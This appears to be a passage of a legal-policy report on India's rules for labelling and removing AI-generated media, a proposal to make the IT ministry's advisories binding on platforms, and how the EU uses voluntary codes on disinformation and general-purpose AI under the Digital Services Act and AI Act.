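| Telling users what is prohibited | December 2023: explain it clearly | A reminder at least every three months, with extra warnings from services that make synthetic media | Nothing |
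| Removal | November 2023: within 36 hours of a report | Within three hours of an order, or two hours of a complaint about intimate images or impersonation | The longer deadlines |
| Under-tested models | 1 March 2024: get permission and warn users. 15 March 2024: label unreliable output | No such duty | The whole demand |
| Status reports | 1 March 2024: report within 15 days | No such duty | The whole demand |
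| Bias and elections | March 2024: do not permit bias or threaten elections | Measures against fabricated events, such as election violence | The general duty on bias |

### Did the advisories lead to the rules?

The wording is strong evidence of a link between the advisories and the rules. The March 2024 phrase "permanent unique metadata or identifier" reappears word for word in the October 2025 draft. In the final rules, the ministry loosened it to "permanent metadata or other appropriate technical provenance mechanisms", including a unique identifier. The marking must still lead back to the service that made the content.

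But the same ministry wrote all these texts, and drafters often reuse their own language. The shared phrase shows that MeitY kept its idea for two years, not that sending the letter made any difference. Officials could have reached the same rule without sending it.

Official references are even weaker evidence. In its questions and answers, MeitY attributes the amendments to rapid advances in AI and the resulting harms, including fraud, non-consensual intimate images and misinformation, but does not mention its earlier advisories.

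India would probably have made some rules even without the advisories. The Mandanna video had already alarmed politicians, the Delhi High Court had pushed the government to study regulation, and the Grok dispute added urgency. An independent cause is most plausible for the deadlines, since no advisory had asked for three-hour or two-hour limits. The Grok dispute may also explain why MeitY added the duty to prevent unlawful images after the draft. But both of the ministry's March 2024 letters had already told platforms not to let their AI tools help users produce unlawful content, so the dispute may only have persuaded it to enforce an old request.

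The advisories probably mattered most in the choice of remedy. By 2025 MeitY had a ready-made design for marking deepfakes, and companies had been on notice of it for more than a year. The ministry may also have learned from its March 2024 letter what to leave out. The letter required companies to get permission for under-tested models, but the ministry withdrew that demand after immediate protest and did not include it in the draft or the final rules. A company that wants to influence later legislation therefore has a good reason to object to an advisory, even one it could safely ignore.

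### WITNESS's objections and the government's reasons

The government's main argument is that platforms need to act faster, and officials told Singh that 36 hours was too long once content had gone viral. They also expect labels to help viewers tell real footage from synthetic. WITNESS accepts the need for speed when an image does new harm each time someone sees it, as with child sexual abuse material or intimate images shared without the subject's consent. But it objects to giving platforms the same three hours for a defamation complaint as for child exploitation, with no warning to the user and no appeal. WITNESS argues that during an election or protest, someone could get genuine footage removed by alleging that it was synthetic.

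The severity of this danger depends on who makes the decision. The three-hour limit starts with a court order or an official's reasoned notice, so the platform is not judging a stranger's allegation alone. That protects users from malicious complaints but gives them little protection from officials, who may be the subject of the footage. The two-hour limit starts with a private complaint, and the platform must decide alone. It can usually recognise a nude image quickly, but it may struggle to tell within two hours whether a video impersonates a politician or merely mocks one.

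In October 2026 a High Court held that the authorities must notify affected users of takedown orders as a matter of natural justice, although the rules do not require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). WITNESS had asked for such a requirement a year earlier, but the ministry did not adopt it.

The second dispute is about detection. Large platforms must check users' declarations with "appropriate technical measures", but WITNESS says its tests of detection tools found significant numbers of false alarms and missed fakes. Tech Policy Press describes an authentic photograph of a Tehran protest that someone had altered with an editing tool. People then used detection results against the protesters. A record of what the tool had changed would have let viewers verify the original.

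Such records already exist in an open standard called C2PA, which attaches a signed history of edits to a file. India requires permanent metadata but names no common standard, so one platform may be unable to read another's marking. The rules also don't require a cryptographic signature that would expose tampering. WITNESS recommends California's approach, which is to require by law an industry-accepted standard without choosing one. This would still leave the flexibility that the ministry can reasonably argue for, since a rule that named a technology could soon be out of date.

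WITNESS won some changes. The ministry limited the rules to audio and visual material, exempted routine edits and dropped the 10% label, all of which the group welcomed. It did not accept the group's proposal that the companies that build AI models share responsibility. Sam Gregory, the group's director, had argued in its submission on the draft that "we cannot regulate AI by only regulating intermediaries."

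### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The main duties to prevent and label synthetic media fall on any intermediary that offers "a computer resource which may enable, permit, or facilitate" its creation. On their own, the quoted words could describe almost any image generator, but the company must also be an intermediary, which the IT Act defines by its handling of other people's content.

A company that runs a website turning written requests into pictures could argue that each picture belongs to the user who asked for it, and that the company only processed the request. If a court agreed, it would treat the company as an intermediary, which would have to label the pictures and could claim immunity if it met the conditions. A court could instead decide that the company made the picture itself and was therefore its originator, the Act's term for whoever generates or sends an electronic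 message. The company would then have no immunity for the picture, but also no labelling duty under these rules. A developer that wants immunity therefore has to accept an intermediary's duties.

Mohapatra (2026), in *Generative AI*, discusses this question through IndiaMART's lawsuit against OpenAI. The online marketplace sued because ChatGPT had left out links to its site. The Calcutta High Court refused interim relief, holding that the omission was not a trademark injury. That reasoning would apply whether or not ChatGPT was an intermediary.

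Jitin Prasada told Parliament on 29 July 2026 that everything depends on the service and its functions. He was applying the Act's existing definition, and he did not say whether a chatbot meets it. Members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house, had also asked for guidelines to separate AI systems that only give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Prasada announced none, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules*. He said the Act was neutral about technology and any new measures would follow the government's normal legislative procedures.

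Until a court or the government clarifies the rules, they apply more clearly to some developers than to others. X must deal with unlawful images that its users post, whoever made them, and Google must check and label synthetic videos on YouTube. It is less certain whether Google must also label a picture that Gemini makes for a single user. The rules apply least clearly to a developer that only supplies its model to other companies, because those companies run the services that the public uses.

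## India's proposal to make every advisory binding

The February 2026 rules made one piece of advice compulsory, the labelling of deepfakes. On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a much broader change. Draft Rule 3(4) would require intermediaries to follow any advisory the ministry writes about their duties or risk losing their safe harbour. The ministry would then have little need to turn advisories into rules, since ignoring an advisory would already put a platform's safe harbour at risk.

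### The three clauses

Clause (a) of the draft in MeitY's *Inviting feedback/comments of stakeholders on the Draft amendments* (2026) would require an intermediary to "comply with and give effect to" clarifications, advisories, orders, directions, standard operating procedures, codes of practice and guidelines. The change would matter most for advisories and guidelines, which platforms have so far been free to ignore.

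The document must concern the "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation" of Part II of the IT Rules, which sets out intermediaries' due diligence duties. That excludes subjects such as tax or employment, but it lets the ministry interpret its own rules. The February rules require a "prominent" label. The ministry kept that word when it dropped its plan to make the label cover 10% of the picture. Under Rule 3(4), it could issue an advisory defining "prominent" as 10%, which would restore the dropped requirement without a new consultation.

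Clause (b) sets four conditions. Each document must:

- be in writing;
- specify the statutory provision or other legal basis on which it rests;
- specify which intermediaries it applies to and what they must do;
- be consistent with the IT Act and the rules.

The ministry's letter of 1 March 2024 would have had difficulty meeting these conditions. Its key term and its coverage were unclear, and its demand that companies get permission for under-tested models would have needed a basis in Part II, which contains no such duty. The ministry might argue that vetting models is a way to prevent unlawful content, and a court would then have to decide whether the letter applied an existing rule or created a new one. Clause (b) does not require the ministry to publish a document, consult anyone about it or give companies time to prepare.

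Clause (c) adds the consequence. Compliance "shall form part of the due diligence obligations" under section 79. The draft sets no fine.

It is unclear whether the rule would cover advisories that the ministry sent before the rule took effect. The digital rights group Software Freedom Law Center, India (SFLC.in) assumes in its *Initial Statement on the Draft Information Technology* that the rule would not cover them, but warns that an advisory like the one on AI models would bind platforms if the ministry issued it afterwards.

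### What a platform would risk

Suppose the rule is in force and MeitY sends an advisory to social media platforms with built-in chatbots. Citing the rules on synthetic media, the ministry tells them to make their chatbots refuse to imitate a real person's voice without consent, and to send it a monthly report on refusals. One platform considers this excessive and does neither.

If a platform ignores an advisory, nothing may happen at first. Then a user gets the platform's chatbot to clone a shopkeeper's voice and posts a fake recording in which the shopkeeper seems to admit selling adulterated milk. The shopkeeper sues the platform for defamation. The platform argues that section 79 protects it because a user posted the recording. The shopkeeper responds that the platform has no immunity because ignoring the advisory was a failure of due diligence.

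The platform could argue that the advisory did not meet one of the four conditions. If that argument fails, or if the court decides that the platform is not an intermediary for its own chatbot's output, the platform must defend the defamation claim on its merits.

It is uncertain how much immunity a platform would lose. In *CCG NLUD's Written Submission*, a response to the draft from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi, Sarkar, Srivastava and colleagues expect a platform to lose protection only for the content concerned. But clause (c) contains no such limit. Someone defamed in another user's ordinary text post could argue that the missing monthly reports ended the platform's immunity for that post too. A court might well reject this, since the reports had nothing to do with the post, but a platform would probably rather file a short report each month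 than take that risk.

For the same reason, a platform might follow an advisory that its lawyers think is unlawful. The cost of following it is usually known and modest, while testing it in court could expose the platform to an unknown number of claims. Sarkar and colleagues worry about this kind of over-compliance, especially the removal of lawful posts as a precaution.

### Does the statute allow it?

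The submission's main objection is that MeitY has no power to make such a rule. The argument runs as follows:

1. The executive can make only those rules that Parliament has authorised. Courts will strike down a rule that goes further, which lawyers describe as ultra vires, or beyond its powers.
2. Section 87 of the IT Act authorises rules for carrying out the Act, including rules on the steps a platform must take as due diligence.
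3. Draft Rule 3(4) does not set out any steps. It makes future documents binding before anyone has written them.
4. The rule therefore goes beyond the power that Parliament granted.

Most of the disagreement will probably be about the third point. Section 79 already makes immunity conditional on due diligence and on following "such other guidelines as the Central Government may prescribe". The ministry could say that Parliament plainly expected it to issue guidelines, and that the draft only settles how it does so. But the Act defines "prescribed" as prescribed by rules, which suggests that Parliament expected the guidelines to be in the rules themselves, not in letters sent under them. On the wording alone, the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

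The second objection is that advisories under Rule 3(4) would have the effect of rules without being laid before Parliament. Section 87 requires the government to lay every rule before both Houses for a total of thirty days, according to SFLC.in. Sarkar and colleagues cite a 1976 Supreme Court ruling, *Kerala State Electricity Board v. Indian Aluminium Co.*, for the point that this requirement is how Parliament oversees executive law-making, rather than a formality.

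The government can answer that it would have to lay Rule 3(4) itself before Parliament, which could reject the whole arrangement. But members would then have one chance to object to every future advisory, without having read any of them. The legal objection is weaker than the democratic one, because a court would first have to accept that an advisory is in effect a rule. Even then, under *Raza Buland Sugar* (1965), another judgment the submission relies on, skipping a step invalidates a rule only if the step was mandatory.

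### The two precedents

The closest precedent is *Kunal Kamra v. Union of India*, which the Bombay High Court decided in 2024. The government had amended the IT Rules in 2023 so that its fact-checking unit could identify false information about government business, and platforms that kept such posts up would risk their safe harbour. Kamra, a comedian, challenged the amendment. Two judges disagreed with each other, and a third sided with Kamra, so the court struck the amendment down. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the court found that the amendment exceeded section 87 and faulted the government for not laying it before Parliament.

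The fact-checking scheme closely resembles Rule 3(4), because under both a platform's immunity depends on decisions that an arm of the executive has yet to make. But the fact-checking unit would have judged the truth of individual posts about the government, which raises an obvious free speech problem that an advisory on the size of a label does not. A court could follow *Kamra* on the limits of section 87 and still find the new rule less alarming, and even the fact-checking case was close enough to split the judges.

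In the other precedent, *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a platform's duty to remove content arises from a court order or a government notification, and only on the grounds for which the constitution allows limits on speech. Sarkar and colleagues argue that a notification is a form of law under the constitution, while an advisory is only guidance, so the ministry cannot give an advisory the force of a notification by making it part of due diligence.

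This argument is strongest against advisories about what people may post. In October 2026, ahead of protests planned for the 10th, the ministry urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and called for labels, added context and user awareness campaigns, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). It also said that any action platforms took must comply with the IT Act and the rules. If Rule 3(4) had been in force, the ministry could have claimed that a platform slow to act on "misleading" posts had failed in its due diligence, even though no order or notification had identified a single post. A platform that objects to a labelling format or a reporting form could rely much less on *Shreya Singhal*.

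### The ministry's defence

The proposed amendments would do more than clarify existing duties, because they would attach the loss of immunity to advisories, and ministers confirmed in 2024 that their AI advisory was not binding. In its notice, MeitY calls the amendments "clarificatory and procedural in nature", but in the same sentence it says it wants to "strengthen enforceability" of its directions. If the amendments only clarified the law, the question of power would hardly arise, because platforms would already have a duty to follow advisories.

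The four conditions are a better defence of the proposal, because they might make a binding advisory easier for a company to fight than informal pressure. At present, a platform that feels unable to refuse an advisory has little to challenge in court. Under Rule 3(4), the ministry would have to name its legal basis, and a judge could strike down an advisory that lacked one or contradicted the Act.

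This defence has two weaknesses. First, an advisory can be consistent with the Act without being authorised by it. Requiring a warning on every chatbot answer, for example, would not contradict the Act, but Parliament never asked for it. Second, a court would have to find the limit on such advisories in the words "implementation, interpretation or operationalisation", and "interpretation" can be read broadly.

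The other weakness of court review is that someone has to bring the case. Platforms have reasons to comply quietly, and users may not know that an advisory exists, because the ministry need not publish it. For example, SFLC.in says the government never published its directions requiring all devices to carry the Sanchar Saathi app. Publishing every binding advisory would take the ministry little effort, and a duty to do so would let users and researchers go to court as well.

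### The Sahyog ruling

A court in another state has been more favorable to the government. Sahyog is an online portal through which officials send takedown notices to platforms. The Home Ministry's Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre set it up, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). The notices rely on section 79(3)(b), under which a platform loses its immunity if it leaves unlawful content up after the government notifies it.

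X challenged the portal in the Karnataka High Court. It argued that section 79(3)(b) only describes when immunity ends and does not empower officials to order anything removed. X said the government must instead use section 69A, a separate power to block content that comes with procedural safeguards. In September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the challenge and treated *Shreya Singhal* as a ruling on an older version of the IT Rules, from 2011. X and DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, appealed to a larger bench. If higher courts agree with his reading of *Shreya Singhal*, the critics of Rule 3(4) will lose one of their main precedents.

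The ruling helps the ministry less with advisories than with takedown notices. Section 79(3)(b) itself mentions government notification, and a Sahyog notice identifies particular content on a particular platform. An advisory can address a whole class of companies about their general conduct, and Sarkar and colleagues argue that section 79 was not designed for that. A court could therefore accept all of Nagaprasanna's reasoning and still strike down Rule 3(4).

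The Supreme Court may settle much of this. On 22 July 2026 it stayed the two Karnataka appeals and two challenges in Bombay while it considered the government's request to hear all four itself, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Kamra brought one of the Bombay cases and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani brought the other. On 11 September the Bombay court adjourned both indefinitely (Benwal 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*). The Supreme Court's stay pauses only the lawsuits, so officials can keep using the portal.

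The Supreme Court also paused a Gujarat case in which Vikas Vijay Nair had asked for a regulatory framework against deepfakes, according to Roy's *Supreme Court stays Gujarat HC case on AI deepfakes*. None of these cases challenges Rule 3(4), but a judgment on how far the executive can use section 79 to instruct platforms would do much to decide such a challenge.

### Still a draft

Rule 3(4) appears not to have taken effect by early December 2026. The ministry gave the public until 14 April to comment, 15 days after publishing the draft, and promised not to disclose the submissions to anyone. The headline of the August Hindustan Times report said MeitY was "set to" bring the rule into force separately, but the official cited in the report said only that the ministry "may" do so. There have been no later reports that it has.

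Some lawyers have described the proposed rule as if it were already law. *Tightening the Safe Harbour* (Shah and Sundaram, 2026), an article published on 23 April for the firm IndiaLaw LLP, said that the ministry had promulgated the amendments and that following its advisories was now a mandatory part of due diligence. The ministry has not yet enacted the amendments, and its text has blanks for the gazette number and starting date. A company that relied on the article would already be treating every advisory as a condition of its immunity, which is roughly what the ministry wants.

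### Shrinking the safe harbour itself

Meanwhile the government has been considering whether to withdraw immunity from platforms that use algorithms to rank posts. Such a platform "is no longer just a pipeline", a senior official said in Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026). Only services that carry messages between users without interfering would keep their immunity. The talks were at a preliminary stage in November, and the official expected consultations to take some time. The talks also covered closer oversight of platforms and advance notice about products, according to SFLC.in's (2026) summary of an Indian Express report.

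Officials have also questioned individual companies' claims to immunity. In September the government asked whether Meta counts as an intermediary for the advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, as Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reported. The Supreme Court has shown impatience too. In 2024 it ruled that platforms cannot claim safe harbour unless they report child sexual abuse material to the police, as a separate statute requires. It returned to the subject on 15 October 2026 in *Just Rights For Children Alliance vs S. Harish* (2026), an order with one part on the need to "rethink and move beyond Section 79" and another on exemplary fines. The 2024 ruling shows that due diligence can include duties from outside the IT Rules, but Parliament had enacted that duty, and it does not enact advisories.

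These plans could make Rule 3(4) harder to enforce, because the ministry can threaten to remove a platform's immunity only while the platform has it. If Parliament withdrew immunity from every service that ranks posts, nearly all the large social media companies would have none to lose by ignoring an advisory, and the government would need fines or some other penalty. However, officials have spoken of ending "blanket" protection, so a narrower immunity might survive, and the ministry could still attach conditions to it.

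The same officials want people to be able to ask platforms directly to remove deepfakes and intimate images of themselves. They told Business Standard that removing most such content currently takes a police complaint or a court order. But the February rules already give platforms two hours to act on a private complaint about intimate images or impersonation, so either the officials had some further mechanism in mind or the existing one is not working well.

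The December advisory on showing users takedown notices is unusual because it would help users against the state. It does not cover blocking orders under section 69A, according to Hindustan Times. The ministry may have been responding to an October ruling by the Punjab and Haryana High Court, reported in LiveLaw's *Social Media Users Must Be Given Copy Of Govt Intimation To Intermediary* (2026), though nothing published so far confirms this.

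Rule 3(4) would do little to enforce this advisory. Safe harbour protects a platform from liability for content it hosts, so a user whose post was removed without explanation would gain nothing if the platform lost that protection.

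## The EU disinformation code as a benchmark for platforms

India's IT ministry wants platforms to follow its advisories or lose their immunity. The European Union has given its voluntary Code of Conduct on Disinformation legal weight in a different way. Platforms, advertising firms, fact-checkers and campaign groups that sign the code promise to take steps against false and misleading content, and any of them can leave. But since 1 July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has treated the code as a benchmark for judging whether the largest platforms are meeting a separate, binding duty.

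### From pledge to benchmark

Companies first signed the code in 2018 as pure self-regulation. When the Commission reviewed the first year, it found that the code lacked performance indicators and shared definitions, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission assesses effectiveness of Code of Practice on Disinformation*. If a platform reported that it had removed a million fake accounts, nobody could tell whether that was most of them or a small fraction.

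In May 2021 the Commission published detailed guidance on what a stronger code should contain. The signatories rewrote the code, but according to Griffin's *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act* (2024), people generally understood that the Commission would not accept a text that fell short of its expectations. Thirty-four organisations presented the new version on 16 June 2022. The Commission said on its website that it did not endorse the code but considered that the code as a whole met those expectations.

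The code now has 43 commitments, divided into 128 measures, and platforms report information under most of these measures. Under Commitment 14, for example, a platform reports how many manipulative practices, such as fake accounts, it found in each EU country and what action it took. The largest platforms report every six months.

The signatories wrote the 2022 text with the Digital Services Act in mind, the EU law on online services adopted four months later. In July 2024 national regulators urged them to turn the code into a formal code under the Act (Euronews, 2024), and that October the signatories asked for an assessment. On 13 February 2025 the Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators, separately concluded that the code met the Act's conditions, according to Hermanns's *Commission and EBDS endorse the integration of the Code of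 Practice* (2025). The recognition took effect on 1 July 2025, at the signatories' request.

The signatories made only technical amendments and small changes to the preamble, according to *The Code*, on the Code of Conduct on Disinformation's website. Recognition mattered because independent auditors would now check the promises, and the Commission could draw conclusions about a platform's legal compliance from whether it kept them.

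### The duty behind the code

The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The text published by the Council of the EU links those duties to codes of conduct as follows:

1. Under Article 34, a very large platform must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health and children. The article does not name disinformation, which comes in mainly as a threat to elections and public debate.
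2. Under Article 35, the platform must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. The article lists eleven kinds of measure that this may include, and one of them is cooperating with other platforms through a code of conduct.
3. Under Article 45, the Commission and the Board encourage voluntary codes, and the Commission may invite platforms to help draw them up. Together they monitor whether a code achieves its objectives. If signatories systematically fail to comply, the Commission and the Board may "invite" them to take the necessary action.
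4. Under Article 37, the platform must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks the platform's duties under the Act and also any commitments it has made under a code. If the verdict is anything short of "positive", the auditor makes recommendations, and the platform has a month to adopt a report that sets out how it will follow them or why it will not.
5. If the Commission finds that a platform has breached the Act, it can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue, a limit that RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026) mentions. The platform must also propose a plan to fix the breach, and under Article 75 the plan may include joining a code.

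The most disputed passage about codes is in recital 104 of the Act. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law that explain its purpose and guide its interpretation, but they create no duties. Under recital 104, the Commission may consider a very large platform's compliance with a code an appropriate way to reduce risk. If a platform refuses "without proper explanations" to take part when the Commission invites it, the Commission could take the refusal into account, where relevant, when deciding whether the platform has broken the Act. Under the same recital, joining a code and carrying it out does not in itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

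The Commission needs something like the code because Article 35 is vague. An auditor with only the words "reasonable, proportionate and effective" can hardly tell whether a platform has done enough about fake accounts. Griffin worries that platforms left to interpret these words themselves would address only the risks they find convenient, and that courts would take years to correct them. A detailed code gives the auditor and the Commission a benchmark in the meantime.

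### Whether the code is mandatory

Commentators disagree about how much force this gives the code. Griffin considers participation and compliance "effectively mandatory" for the largest platforms. In *Soft law, hardcore?* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), the lawyers Tahireh Panahi and Andressa de Bittencourt Siqueira fear that the threat of sanctions could force a platform to sign "voluntarily". But King, O'Keeffe and English, lawyers at A&L Goodbody, write in *EU's Code of Conduct on Disinformation Integrated into DSA* (2025) that a signatory does not infringe the Act merely by failing to comply with the code.

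King and colleagues are right about the wording of the Act. Article 45 describes codes as voluntary, and recital 103 protects the freedom to decide whether to take part. Article 35 lists joining a code only among the measures that a platform "may" take. The Commission can fine a platform for breaching the Act itself or for breaking commitments that the Commission has made binding. A company offers these commitments to settle a case, and the Commission makes them binding by formal decision. A promise in the disinformation code does not become a binding commitment automatically.

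Signing does create some binding duties. The platform must let an auditor examine its code commitments and must respond to the findings. Denying the auditor access would breach Article 37 even if the platform had kept every commitment.

Griffin's argument relies more on pressure than on wording. When Twitter, now X, left the code in May 2023, Commission vice-president Věra Jourová said that its compliance with EU law would be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Article 35 is so broad that officials have a lot of room to act on such a warning. But calling the code "effectively mandatory" is too strong. X was still outside it in July 2025, and by early 2025 other large platforms had dropped many of the measures they had agreed to. The Commission could cite a broken promise as evidence that a platform had breached Article 35, but it could not impose a fine for the broken promise alone.

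### Three ways to deal with the code

Suppose a video platform has 60 million monthly users in the EU, and a national election is coming. In its risk assessment, the platform finds that fake accounts are likely to spread recordings that imitate the candidates' voices.

If a platform signs every commitment relevant to its service, keeps them all and receives a positive opinion from its auditor, the Commission may accept this as an appropriate response to the risk. The spread of some fake recordings would not by itself prove a breach, because Article 35 requires reasonable measures, not perfect results. But the Commission could still find that the platform should have done more, for example if most of the recordings spread through a new feature that the code's drafters had not foreseen.

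According to the European Commission's *Commission endorses the integration of the voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), only "full adherence" may count as appropriate risk mitigation. Signatories choose which commitments to sign, so a platform that left out those on fact-checking could get a positive audit on everything it signed and still not qualify.

Suppose a platform signs a commitment in the code to enforce a policy against malicious deepfakes, then cuts the team responsible and stops enforcing it. The auditor gives a negative opinion on that commitment and recommends restoring the team. Within a month, the platform must say how it will do so or justify its refusal, and it must later publish the audit report.

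The Commission would then have to decide whether the platform's remaining measures were reasonable, proportionate and effective. If the platform had replaced the team with a detection system that worked better, it would probably still be complying with the law, despite having broken its promise. If it had not replaced the team at all, the Commission would have a strong case under Article 35, because the platform would struggle to argue that a measure it had promised to take was unreasonable. A platform with global revenue of €10 billion would face a fine of up to €600 million.

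The platform could also drop the commitment. Under the code, a signatory may do this when a commitment is no longer relevant or practicable, after discussing the change with the code's task-force and explaining its reasons. Future audits would then not cover the commitment, but dropping it would not reduce the risk to the election.

A platform that never signs the code has no commitments for an auditor to check, but it must still assess and reduce the same risks. Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation* argues that such a platform must show that its own measures are at least as effective as the code's. The Digital Services Act does not set that test. A platform could in principle meet Article 35 with measures that were somewhat weaker than the code's but still reasonable and effective. Officials would probably compare the two,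 and the platform would have to explain the difference. A policy brief by the think tank interface is closer to the Act's text in arguing that refusing to join does not necessarily mean non-compliance, but that the platform must explain clearly how else it will meet its duties.

Recital 104 adds less pressure here than people often suppose, because it concerns only platforms that refuse a Commission invitation without proper explanation. It does not apply to a platform that was never invited, and a refusal should not count against a platform that gave good reasons for it.

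### How well the audits can measure compliance

All three cases depend on the audits, which have a weakness. The Act requires auditors to be independent. They may not, for instance, take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years. But under the code's preamble, each large platform gives its auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the signatories expect these to differ between companies. The Commission may therefore be measuring platforms against the code while each platform helps decide how its own compliance is measured.

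In Jahangir's *The EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2025), Stephan Mündges of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network complains that this leaves platforms "wiggle room" and that the Commission has given too little guidance for anyone to judge the quality of the audits. When recognition took effect, Clare Melford, who runs the Global Disinformation Index, told Jahangir that auditors may not know what to look for and that nobody was systematically drawing on the expertise of civil society groups.

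### Enforcement since recognition

In March 2026, the signatories published their first reports since the code was recognized, covering July to December 2025. In its announcement, *Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026), the European Commission called the code a "significant and meaningful benchmark" but mentioned no enforcement based on it.

The Commission has meanwhile enforced other parts of the Act. The Act itself requires platforms to let users report content and appeal moderation decisions, and RPC describes preliminary findings on how platforms do this. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking binding rules on transparency and deceptive design, not for leaving the code.

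Older cases are closer to the code's subject. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 18 December 2023, according to a European Ombudsman decision, and against TikTok and Meta in 2024. Panahi and de Bittencourt Siqueira noted that these cases partly concerned disinformation, and thought the Commission might use them to bring X back into the code or make TikTok comply with it. All these proceedings began before the code was recognised, when it had no formal role as a benchmark. Auditors could not cover the code's commitments before 1 July 2025, so the first full year of audit evidence runs to mid-2026.

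### Commitments on AI-made content

Three of the code's commitments deal with AI-made content:

- Under Commitment 14, platforms adopt and enforce policies against manipulative practices, a list that includes malicious deepfakes alongside fake accounts and impersonation.
- Under Commitment 15, signatories that run AI systems and spread AI-generated content promise to "take into consideration" the transparency duties and the bans on manipulation in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. They also confirm that they have policies against such manipulation, for example warning users or detecting the content.
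- Under Commitment 20, signatories develop tools that help users check where content came from and how someone has edited it. The code gives C2PA, the open standard for signed edit histories, as an example.

Commitment 15 would make a poor benchmark. An auditor could check whether a platform has a policy, but it is hard to see how one could prove that a company had failed to take a law into consideration. The Act is more specific, and the measures listed in its Article 35 include prominent markings on deepfakes that could pass as authentic and an easy way for users to flag them. India's labelling rule imposes a fixed duty, but these measures are options for dealing with a risk, so a platform that chose another effective method could comply without labels.

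The code also covers few of the companies that build AI models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Adobe had signed by February 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic had not. Griffin notes that the Act's drafters did not foresee how quickly generative AI would spread, and argues that updating a code is a more practical way to fill such gaps than amending the law. This would require signatories to agree to stronger promises about AI.

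### The hate speech code

The Commission had recognised a code on illegal hate speech in the same way a few weeks earlier. Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Microsoft agreed the original code in 2016, and the Commission issued a favourable opinion on a revised version on 20 January 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Opinion of 20.1.2025 on the assessment of the Code of conduct*, 2025). Auditors also check compliance with this code every year. Covington's *Introduction of the Revised Code of Conduct and the Digital Services Act* (2025) describes a further monitoring exercise, after which signatories summarise what they have done about illegal hate speech.

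X remained a signatory of the hate speech code after leaving the disinformation code, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech*. The hate speech code is easier to use as a benchmark, because signatories promise to review at least two-thirds of hate speech notices within 24 hours, and an auditor can count how many they reviewed in time.

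### The objection about lawful speech

The hate speech code concerns content that is already illegal, but most disinformation is lawful. Critics object that the Commission is using the disinformation code to restrict speech that no legislature has banned. Panahi and de Bittencourt Siqueira add that private companies helped write the standards, so some businesses are in effect making rules for others and for users. Griffin, who is more favourable to codes, also questions whether informal talks between industry and unelected officials are a legitimate way to settle such contested issues.

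Criticism from the United States is blunter. In May 2025, House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan and four other members of Congress wrote to EU commissioner Michael McGrath, arguing that the Act requires platforms to censor disinformation. They also argued that most companies will not run separate moderation systems for Europe, so European standards would restrict Americans' speech.

Jahangir's *EU Disinformation Code Takes Effect Amid Censorship Claims and Trade Tensions* (2025) quotes the Commission's reply. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the code "is not geared toward content removal" and aims to protect users from manipulation and give them more context. A spokesperson also said, "Compliance with the Code is voluntary. Compliance with the DSA is not."

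Much of the code fits Regnier's description. Labels on political advertising, data for researchers and rules against fake accounts do not require a platform to judge whether a post is true, but Measure 18.2 does. Under it, platforms adopt policies to limit the spread of harmful false or misleading information, for example by prohibiting such content, ranking it lower or not recommending it. The policies should be proportionate and respect freedom of expression, and each platform chooses its methods. Still, a platform that adopts such a policy to satisfy the Commission will restrict some lawful posts.

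The argument that the code is voluntary is also weaker than it sounds, because the code matters as a benchmark when the Commission enforces the Act's binding duties. The Act's protections for users give the Commission a better argument. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or reduces its visibility because it is illegal or breaks the platform's terms must generally tell the user why. Under Article 20, the user can challenge the decision free of charge. If a platform demotes a lawful post under a disinformation policy, the user can therefore find out and contest it. But the complaint is against the platform and its terms, and the user may never learn how far pressure from the Commission shaped those terms.

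## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

The disinformation code was seven years old when the Commission began to judge platforms by it. For general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, the EU passed the law first and added a voluntary code later. The AI Act became law in August 2024 and set broad duties for the providers of these models, the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Independent experts then wrote the code to fill in the detail. The Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply.

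A developer that rejects the EU code must still meet the duties in the AI Act, which came before the code, and show in some other way that it is meeting them. India's 2024 advice on labels, by contrast, had no labelling rule behind it.

### The duties behind the code

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation on the model, including how it trained and tested it, and hand this to the authorities on request;
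- give companies that build products on the model the information they need to do so;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and must assess and reduce their systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against intruders.

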